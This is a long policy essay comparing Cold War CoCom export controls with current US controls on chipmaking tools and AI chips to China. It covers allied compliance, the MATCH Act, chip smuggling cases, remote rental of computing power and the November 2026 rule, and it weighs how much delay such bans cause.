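For the most important chipmaking tools, BIS has made both rules much stricter. In October 2023 it set the de minimis share for advanced lithography machines at 0%, so even a tiny American part can make a machine subject to US export controls.

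In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with American equipment. Nearly every modern tool contains such a chip. CSIS says the rule could conceivably apply to every company's chipmaking tools, anywhere in the world, including a Chinese tool built entirely with Chinese chips.

BIS wanted to influence American companies that had moved production to countries such as Malaysia, and foreign companies with a lot to lose. It did not expect Chinese companies to obey. It also exempted exports from allied countries with equivalent controls, so a Dutch or Japanese company can export tools from home under its own government's law. South Korea had no such controls, so its toolmakers were subject to the American rule.

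### The Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States had tried to apply its law to European companies before, with poor results. In the early 1980s, several of them had contracts to supply equipment for a natural gas pipeline from Siberia towards Western Europe. Its pumping stations needed gas turbines, whose rotors came from the American company General Electric or from a French company licensed to use its designs.

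President Reagan disliked the pipeline project, which would make Europe more dependent on Soviet gas and earn Moscow hard currency. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, he barred American companies from supplying equipment for it. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The extended ban applied even to contracts they had already signed.

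The European governments were furious. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister called the policy economic warfare against allies. Their governments told companies to ignore the ban and deliver the equipment, and France formally ordered one American-owned manufacturer to do so. In response, Washington cut off American supplies to some of the companies, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the Soviet Union was "virtually unaffected".

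The 1982 dispute gives reason for caution about the foreign direct product rule, which relies on a similar legal claim. But the suppliers then were in a stronger position than ASML or TSMC is today. General Electric had shipped some of the rotors before the sanctions, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make more, so the suppliers could finish the job with what they had. A modern chip factory constantly needs American parts, software and engineers, and ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in California.

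The more important difference may be political. The European governments wanted the gas and the jobs, and were willing to order their companies to break American law. No allied government has yet done that over chips.

### How the Netherlands and Japan came into line

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, and the Dutch government granted a licence. American officials lobbied against the sale. The licence expired in 2019, the Dutch government did not renew it, and SMIC never got the machine. The American request was modest by later standards, because it concerned one very advanced product that ASML had not yet sold to anyone in China.

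In October 2022, the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to China, and it later asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to do the same. Bown warned in January 2023 that without an agreement, Dutch and Japanese companies could take over the sales that American companies had given up. News of an agreement among the three governments came out a few days later.

Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced DUV machines that September. Japan avoided naming China in its rules. In 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for some older DUV machines, which the United States had until then controlled under its own rules.

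Chinese companies had almost a year between the American announcement and the allied controls, and they used it to stockpile equipment, especially DUV machines. CoCom would have avoided this problem because its decisions applied to all members at once.

The allies' willingness is harder to judge. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a former Biden administration official who said that the Netherlands had agreed only "under significant duress", with the threat of extraterritorial controls in the background. The administration later told its allies that it might use its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology.

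The 2023 agreement was voluntary only in a limited sense. The exemption in the December 2024 rules gives allied governments a similarly limited choice between writing their own controls and having their companies come under the American ones.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may now add a deadline to the threat. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would ban sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls.

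The bill as introduced would also cut off five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC, from foreign tools, servicing and technical support. If allied governments did not make enough progress by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who sponsored the bill in the Senate.

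Supporters of the MATCH Act make the same complaint that American companies made about CoCom. The House sponsor's announcement, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, argues that American restrictions on tools are tighter than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". They have a point, because if a Japanese company sells the machine that an American company may not, China still gets its factory. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Washington used to impose controls first and give the Dutch and Japanese time to follow, and that Congress has lost patience with this approach.

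The Dutch government has a great deal to lose from restrictions on ASML's sales to China. Chinese customers provided about a fifth of the company's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. In November, Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that the Dutch called the MATCH Act's reach unacceptable between partners. Trade minister Sjoerdsma planned to lobby against the bill in Washington on 9 and 10 December. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

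For a few days, it seemed the Dutch might get more time. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and might have to wait until the new year.

Later that day, however, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll, reported that the MATCH Act is one of the three chip-export bills in it. The act's final terms may differ from those of April.

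### Concentrated supply and allied consent

Supporters of the chip controls can reasonably argue that the controls are in a much stronger position than CoCom's were. There are only a few suppliers, all in friendly countries, and each depends on American technology. A Chinese buyer refused an EUV machine by ASML can't get one from another company, whereas a Soviet buyer refused by one machine-tool company could try a dozen others. The American government can also punish any supplier that breaks the rules, so it doesn't need its allies to agree to every restriction, as it did in CoCom.

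*Hard Then, Harder Now* accepts that supply is concentrated but finds the other conditions worse than in the Cold War. The Soviet army directly threatened Western Europe, whereas China is far from the Netherlands. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The allies therefore give up more money to meet a threat that most of them feel less strongly. They also lack a regular forum like CoCom for settling disagreements.

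Bown adds that democratic governments need to persuade voters that a policy serves their own country, which is difficult if it looks like an American order. Harsher penalties can also discourage allies from agreeing to new controls. After Congress authorised sanctions in 1988 against foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules, allies had more reason to keep new products off the control list, because their companies would suffer if caught selling them. CoCom ended before anyone could see how much difference this made.

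But American pressure can also make it easier for an ally to comply. A government that fears Chinese retaliation may prefer to tell Beijing that it had no choice. CSIS suggests that this might make Seoul comfortable with its position. When *Hard Then, Harder Now* came out, South Korea had passed no export controls of its own against China, but its companies had reduced their exports of advanced chips to comply with American rules. The rules also help the Dutch, whose company ASML was threatening to move abroad in early 2024. Moving is now less attractive because the rules apply wherever ASML makes its machines.

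On the evidence up to December 2026, concentrated supply has affected compliance more than resentment has. The Dutch and Japanese governments have complained for years but have added controls rather than removed them. The sharpest disputes have been over how far the controls should extend beyond the newest technology. The Netherlands gave up the EUV sale with little public protest but is now strongly contesting controls on older machines and their repair.

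This suggests that the controls are strongest on EUV machines and the best AI chips, where there are few suppliers and the allies lose relatively little existing business. They are weaker on older tools, where the lost sales are larger and more companies can offer a substitute. The MATCH Act would apply the most pressure on these older tools. American law could probably still force ASML to comply, because the company cannot easily do without American parts. It is less certain that the Dutch government would keep writing and enforcing its own controls. If it stopped, BIS would find it hard to do that work alone, because it has only a few hundred staff to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

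## Ways round a ban: smuggling, espionage and rented computing

Even when manufacturers obey an export control, the target state can try to get the goods without a licence. The Soviet Union used spies and front companies. Smugglers have taken AI chips to China in much the same way, but Chinese companies have also been able to rent restricted hardware in another country and use it over a network, which Soviet factories could not do.

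### How the Soviet Union collected Western technology

Soviet spies worked from a list of Western technology that the country's weapons-building ministries wanted. Every year the ministries sent requests for equipment and documents to the Military-Industrial Commission, a government body known by its Russian initials, VPK. The commission ranked the requests, gave them budgets and passed them to the intelligence services. Within the KGB, Directorate T handled scientific and technical espionage, and its officers worked abroad under cover as diplomats and trade officials. Military intelligence and the East European services worked from the same list.

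Western governments learned this from Vladimir Vetrov, a Directorate T officer who gave French intelligence thousands of its documents in 1981 and 1982. A 1985 CIA report estimated that there were more than 3,500 requests a year and that the collectors met about a third of them, at least in part.

In 1982 American intelligence agencies estimated that about 70% of the militarily significant Western technology reaching the Soviet Union came through Soviet and East European intelligence services. These services also bought goods through front companies, so the figure includes smuggling as well as stolen blueprints. It covers only technology that arrived, so it doesn't show how much of what the Soviet Union wanted it managed to get. It can be used to argue that the embargo leaked badly, or that it worked, since the Soviet Union would have had little need for spies if it could have ordered the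 technology openly. The estimate is also open to doubt, because the agencies wanted tighter controls and nobody could count the total.

Smuggled computers usually went through a third country. In 1983 the West German businessman Richard Müller had powerful American VAX computers shipped to a company in South Africa, which was allowed to have them. The machines were on their way to the Soviet Union through Europe when customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized much of the shipment that November.

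### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the most notorious Cold War sale, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, agreed in 1981 to sell a Soviet trading organisation four giant milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so the company told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model. Kongsberg supplied the computers that guided the cutting. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they could shape submarine propellers very accurately. A well-shaped propeller makes fewer bubbles as it turns, which makes the submarine harder to hear.

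CoCom learned of the sale when a Japanese trader who had worked on the deal reported it in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denials. Police in Tokyo made arrests in 1987, only after more than a year of American pressure.

Washington reacted more harshly than the Japanese court did. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. The court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen (roughly $16,000) for a sale worth about $17 million and gave two of its employees suspended sentences.

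It is still unclear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. American politicians said that restoring the lost advantage could cost tens of billions of dollars. But some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived, and the American naval officer John Walker had been selling secrets to the KGB since the late 1960s, so the Soviet navy probably already knew how easily the Americans could track it. In any case, penalties imposed in 1987 could not recover the machines, which could go on cutting propellers for an entire fleet.

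### How smugglers move AI chips

AI chips are much easier to move than milling machines. A server holding eight of them fits on a pallet, costs several hundred thousand dollars and looks like any other server. The usual method resembles Müller's. A company in a permitted country places the order and names itself or a local customer as the final user. Once the servers arrive, someone relabels them and sends them on to China.

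In one case, the smugglers operated from the United States. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. Prosecutors said that they had used false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, and that more than $50 million of the money came from China. Others in the same network allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and described the chips on shipping forms as adapters.

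No one has yet made a similar admission in a larger case. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They allege that the three arranged about $2.5 billion of server sales to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent many of the machines to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators put dummy servers in a warehouse so that auditors would mistake them for the real ones.

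In a joint statement in November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that seventeen defendants had been charged in six investigations into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. The cases above are part of that total. The same month, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware) reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would contain more than 7,000 chips at the usual eight per server.

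Huawei seems to have got far more computing power without smuggling any finished chips. In 2024 TSMC discovered that a processor it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, matched one inside Huawei's AI chips. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. CSIS has reported that TSMC made more than two million of these processors. Each does arithmetic about a third as fast as an H100, so together they would equal more than 600,000 H100s. However, some will have been faulty, and all need scarce high-bandwidth memory. The Sophgo case explains why BIS told chip factories in January 2025 to presume that an advanced processor is restricted. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

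### How many chips get through

The most careful public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security. It puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly press reports about particular deals, and anyone using them has to guess how many deals the reporters missed.

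In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It found servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips selling there for about $489,000, or some $61,000 a chip. At that price, $1 billion buys about 16,000 chips, which is equivalent to about 65,000 a year. That is less than half of Grunewald and Fist's median, but the newspaper counted only what it could document.

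The Super Micro case suggests that the higher figures are plausible. A single group allegedly dealt in $2.5 billion worth of servers, enough to buy about 60,000 chips at around $40,000 each. But prosecutors haven't shown how many of those servers ended up in China, and adding up alleged values from different cases could count the same shipment twice. A reasonable range for recent years is still tens of thousands to several hundred thousand chips a year.

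BIS has few people to look for smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist noted that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau's budget was about $191 million in 2024 and rose to about $235 million for 2026. Hao Global's shipments alone were worth more than two-thirds of the 2026 budget. Congress is considering requiring location checks built into the chips, which would reduce the need for inspection visits.

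However, the Departments of Commerce and Justice reported an eighteen-fold increase in export-control fines over the Biden administration. Large fines will probably deter companies with assets in the United States, such as toolmakers and server makers, more than front companies, which their owners can quickly abandon.

### The Megaspeed affair

In November 2026 the Singaporean company Megaspeed became the best-known suspect in chip smuggling. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) explained that it rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reported that the company had bought between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips. That is nearly as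 many as Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024, though buying them was not in itself an offence.

The Departments of Commerce and Justice said in a joint statement that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

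On 23 November BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for licences to supply them with any item covered by US export law. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any diversion had occurred. A listing requires less evidence than a conviction, so it doesn't establish whether Megaspeed broke the law.

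Megaspeed is alleged to have sent restricted Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's government confirmed that it was looking into possible false declarations about servers that were sent to Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere, according to the Associated Press. Malaysia is also investigating whether the chips left the country. On 24 November, Singapore's prime minister said that his country's investigation would continue, AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported.

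Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all relevant laws. It told reporters that it had cooperated with American inspections and hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It also said it welcomed appropriate scrutiny, according to AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). If an outsider can check the census, it could show whether the chips are still in the data centres, but not who has been using them.

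Most of the publicity was about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over the relationship, though she no longer ran Megaspeed by then. Nvidia's board reinstated him hours before the listing. The relationship is not evidence that any chips went to China.

The affair shows how slowly the controls can work. About seventeen months passed between the inspection and the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to act, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump was right, more inspectors would not have prevented the delay.

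Reports about Megaspeed often fail to distinguish between sending restricted chips to China without a licence, which was illegal throughout, and renting Chinese companies access to chips in Malaysia, which was legal until November 2026.

### Renting a chip instead of buying one

An AI chip can be used from another country because it works on data, whereas a machine tool has to be in the same place as the metal it cuts. A company in Shanghai can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, upload its training data, run the chips for two months and download the finished model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at 16 bits each, so the company can also carry them home on one portable hard drive.

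Some companies also carry the data by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, which held 4.8 petabytes of training data in total. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers were to bring the resulting model home.

Until November 2026, the legality of such an arrangement depended on who owned the chips. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary bought them, BIS required a licence, as it repeated in its May 2026 guidance. But if a Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented them to the Chinese company, nobody needed a licence, because BIS did not treat remote use of a computer as an export. The guidance therefore gave Chinese companies another reason to rent.

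The nearest older parallel is the safeguards the United States attached to some supercomputer exports in the 1980s and 1990s. When it let the American company Cray sell India a supercomputer for forecasting the monsoon, it barred India from using the machine for nuclear or missile work. Such licences could require a guarded building, the seller's staff on site, regular checks of the logs of who had run which programs, and limits on who could log in remotely. Officials were already worried about remote users, but the computer was in the buyer's country and the seller's staff were there to watch it.

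Those safeguards depended on inspectors knowing what to look for in the logs, because programs that simulate weather and programs that simulate explosions do similar calculations. The safeguards also depended on the buyer's government admitting the inspectors, and China refused such visits for high-performance computers until 1998.

A cloud provider today is in some ways a better monitor than Cray's staff were. It owns the machines, knows how many each customer is using and can cut off access at once. But it usually has no right to inspect what the customer is computing, and it has a financial incentive not to ask. The conditions BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026 for H200 sales to China also address remote use, requiring the buyer to screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

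### The rule of 19 November 2026

Under the new rule, BIS controls the shipment of chips to data centres that rent out computing power, but doesn't treat the renting itself as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

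The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the scores of all the chips involved, according to Morrison Foerster. An H200 scores 15,832, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, as would about 2,400 A100s or 214 B300s. If the 300 servers in Kuala Lumpur each held eight chips of the H100's class, their total would be about three times the threshold.

For training the largest models, 760 H200s are not many. At their peak 16-bit speed, they would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which do AI arithmetic as fast as H200s. At that rate, 760 chips could repeat the run in about five months. A Chinese company that stays under the threshold can therefore still train useful models, though two years behind the leaders.

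An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings, because the total covers "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. A customer might still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected providers. Those chips would be nearly useless for training one large model but fine for running a finished one, since different users' questions can be handled on separate networks.

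The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for a local bank and later switches them to a large Chinese customer, the change of use requires a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The de minimis rule does not apply, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That is vaguer than a fine, but a data centre that can't buy new chips will soon be out of date. Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, understandably, given BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. *BIS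 Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a Wiley alert, concludes that the rule narrows those opinions without entirely reversing them. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House, would extend export controls to remote access directly.

BIS will review these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial a Chinese company would face if it tried to import a B300. Renting may therefore remain the easier legal way to use the newest chips, depending on what officials approve. The rule also doesn't seem to cover computing rented from data centres inside the United States, because those chips never left the country.

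A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also warned it might impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia had already said it would not let itself be used to get around the controls.

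The country licences fill a gap in the Entity List. If Megaspeed's owners set up a new company under another name while the affiliates rule is suspended, BIS would have to find it and add it to the list. Now any non-American company in Malaysia needs permission before it gets its first chip, so officials can ask who owns it first. But honest Malaysian companies have to apply too, to an agency that was short of staff before the change.

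BIS may not have wanted all of this. Unusually, BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### Does leakage defeat a ban?

How much smuggling and espionage weaken a ban depends largely on how many of the restricted goods the target needs. Four milling machines were enough to improve the propellers of many submarines, and a stolen blueprint can serve every factory in a country. A smuggled AI chip adds only its own computing power, and a company needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, along with suitable links between them and a great deal of electricity. So a level of smuggling that would have ruined CoCom's control on milling machines may do only modest damage to a control on chips.

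How much smuggling undermines the ban also depends on the ban's purpose. If the United States wants to keep AI chips away from Chinese weapons laboratories, even a little smuggling would probably defeat the ban, because a laboratory may need only a few hundred chips and can outbid everyone else for them. If it wants to limit the total computing power of China's AI industry, smuggling 140,000 chips a year does much less harm to that aim, since American companies buy AI chips by the million. American officials give both reasons for the controls.

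For most Chinese buyers, the ban works like a tax. The Financial Times found that B200 servers cost about 50% more in China than in the United States, so a Chinese company spending $1 billion gets only as many chips as an American company would for $667 million. The Chinese company also gets no warranty. Reuters reported in July 2025 that small repair shops in Shenzhen had begun to fix banned Nvidia chips, with one shop repairing up to 500 a month, so buyers had at least a partial substitute for Nvidia's support.

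A 50% premium is not very high for an illegal good, which suggests that smugglers were meeting much of the demand at that price. But legal renting probably helped hold the price down. Few companies will pay a large premium for a smuggled server, and risk losing it to customs, if they can rent the same model in Malaysia at roughly the market rate. If the November rule stops large rentals, some of that demand will move to smugglers, who will then earn more per server.

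Replacing rented chips with smuggled ones would be worse for the United States in one respect. An operator can cut off a rented chip the day its licence runs out, and American officials can find the building that houses it, whereas a smuggled chip stays in China permanently. Lawler responds that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls in the meantime, and he is right that a model trained on rented chips keeps working after the rental ends. The case for the rule is therefore strongest if smugglers can't replace most of the lost computing power, but BIS can't assume this given shipments as large as those alleged in the Super Micro case.

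## How much delay bans have caused

A ban that leaks can still hurt the target state. It can cause a lasting gap, where the target never gets the capability or falls further behind every year. It can cause a delay, where the target gets the same capability later. Or it may only raise the cost, so that the target keeps pace but pays more. One effect can turn into another. For example, at the 50% premium on smuggled servers, a Chinese company with a fixed budget gets two-thirds as many, so a six-month training run takes nine months.

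Estimates of delay usually start from lead time, which Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, describe as a gap in a critical technology that the leading state can sustain for some years. Analysts can estimate lead time by comparing the two countries' machines. The effect of a ban is harder to estimate:

delay caused by the ban = actual lag − lag without the ban

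Nobody can observe the last term, and most of the disagreement about CoCom and the chip controls is really about its size.

### The Soviet lag in microelectronics

In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. That lead had several causes, so the estimate doesn't show how much delay the controls themselves caused. Mountain was also assessing his own programme and was not a neutral judge. The economist Philip Hanson was more cautious, concluding in a 1981 study that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls Hanson's study authoritative.

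The best-known official figures come from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper based partly on Soviet documents. It estimated the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years a decade later. At the midpoints of these ranges, Soviet industry made roughly sixteen years of progress in ten, moving from about the Western level of 1964 to that of 1980.

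The white paper mostly credited Western manufacturing equipment. The Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of it over about a decade, enough to cover every stage of chip production. Soviet engineers also copied Western chips. They based one microprocessor on Intel's 8080A and kept the American part number to avoid confusion.

These figures measure how much the leaks helped, but they also suggest how much delay a tighter embargo could have caused. If Western equipment saved Soviet industry about six years, withholding all of it might have delayed that industry by up to six years. The Pentagon wanted a tighter embargo, so it had a reason to stress the value of what had leaked.

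Other official estimates differ. An undated CIA text is broadly consistent with the white paper, giving a lag of about five years, down from ten in the mid-1970s. But according to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, a 1986 CIA report put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind. The CIA mostly blamed Soviet management and judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor.

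The lag also varied by product. The intelligence estimate in the CIA's *DECLASSIFICATION REVIEW OF NIE 11-12-83, VOLUMES I AND II* put Soviet military technology generally about five years behind, but up to fifteen in some areas of computing. In *SOVIET COMPUTER TECHNOLOGY*, the CIA expected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American commercial one.

The estimates probably disagree partly because they measure different things, since the Soviet lag was smaller in military electronics than in ordinary production. Even so, the 1985 and 1986 estimates differ by about three and a half years. That is the midpoint of Mountain's range, so the uncertainty about the lag is as large as the effect of the bans that historians are trying to find.

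Saving time on research did not always get weapons into service sooner. The Soviet Union estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved it five years in developing a radar for its own aircraft. Yet the Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the Soviet Union still took about as long as before to field an advanced weapon. Soviet designers were using what they had acquired to build more capable weapons on the old schedule.

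### Why Soviet industry used so little of what it got

The main rival explanation for the Soviet lag is that Soviet industry could not put foreign technology to productive use and learn to improve on it. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and stopping the line to install a new machine put those quotas at risk. They also had no competitors to fear if they kept the old machine.

Merton reports that Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper, while many of the machines stood unused. Managers at a Soviet chemical plant had British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. In 1985 the economist Morris Bornstein concluded that Western technology had raised Soviet productivity only modestly, broadly because the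 Soviet Union had trouble putting it to use.

Levin and colleagues found no substantial evidence that export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. They point out that the United States loosened its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, and that the technology gap did not close. If the controls had been the main obstacle, Soviet industry should have caught up during that decade.

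This test is useful but rough. The Pentagon estimated that the gap in microelectronics shrank by about half, with much of the change coming while the controls were loose. Soviet buyers also obtained restricted equipment illegally throughout, so even in the strict periods the controls were looser in practice than on paper. Microelectronics was also a military priority, so it got money and good engineers first. Poor absorption of technology may be a good explanation for the civilian economy's lag but a weaker one for the chip industry's.

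Better data might have settled how much delay the embargo caused, but a National Academies study reported that there were no reliable figures even for how much American trade the controls affected. Merton suggests that the best indirect evidence of the embargo's effect is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against it. On balance, CoCom seems to have caused a delay of a few years in microelectronics and much less in most other industries.

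*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that controls will work less well on China because Chinese companies are much better at absorbing technology than Soviet organizations were. That ability lets them do more with the technology that gets through, but it also means they lose more when technology is blocked. A Soviet design office lost nothing by failing to get a photocopier it would have left unused, whereas a Chinese AI company would have used every H100 it was denied.

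### The argument from chips to power

The case for controlling AI chips depends on three premises:

1. If China gets fewer advanced chips, it has less compute.
2. If it has less compute, its AI is weaker or reaches fewer users.
3. If its AI is weaker or reaches fewer users, it has less military and economic power.

Chinese companies have so far fallen well short of replacing the restricted chips by smuggling them, renting them abroad or buying Chinese ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint, but accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

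*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China 15%. The gap has probably grown since, because American companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data-centre infrastructure in 2025. Electricity does not explain the difference, since China has plenty of it. The estimate counts machines by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia do not appear in China's 15%.

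But the controls caused only part of this gap. American companies were already outspending Chinese ones five to one in 2022, and the controls began only in October of that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and set off an investment boom in the United States. The controls helped widen the gap to ten to one, but the boom would have widened it anyway.

A ban may also increase the compute available to American companies. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) notes that American AI companies are short of chips and compete for them with foreign buyers. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip it is barred from selling to China will go to another buyer, quite possibly in the United States.

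### Efficiency and the cost of serving users

Critics of the controls mostly dispute the second premise. Chatham House argues that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, and that Chinese companies have adapted to the chip shortage. DeepSeek released a very capable model far more cheaply than its American competitors by managing memory better and training partly on synthetic data (text written by another model).

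Efficiency gains like these are real, but most are small compared with the shortage. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported a technique that made training about 25% more efficient with almost no overhead. Moonshot would need seven or eight such gains to make up for a fivefold difference in compute, and American developers would have to adopt none of them. That is unlikely because Moonshot published the method, and a company with more chips can use the same technique and gain more from it.

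Developers also use a lot of compute to find better algorithms. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps in talent and applications came from its gap in compute. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so its researchers learn less, and the best of them leave for ones with more chips.

Even if a Chinese company matches the best American model, it still has to run its own model for customers. Training happens once, but the computing needed to serve users grows with every question they ask. As a rough estimate, if a model uses 50 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and each weight takes about two operations, then each token takes about 10¹¹ operations. An H100-class chip running at an eighth of its peak speed could write roughly 100 million tokens a day.

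| Use | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek's V3 in two months | About 2,000 |
| 100 million people, each using 10,000 tokens a day to chat | About 10,000 |
| 100 million people, each with AI agents using a million tokens a day | About 1,000,000 |

The shortage may therefore hurt China more in using AI than in training leading models. The Chinese government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% of the economy by 2027, and agents that work through long tasks need far more compute than chatbots.

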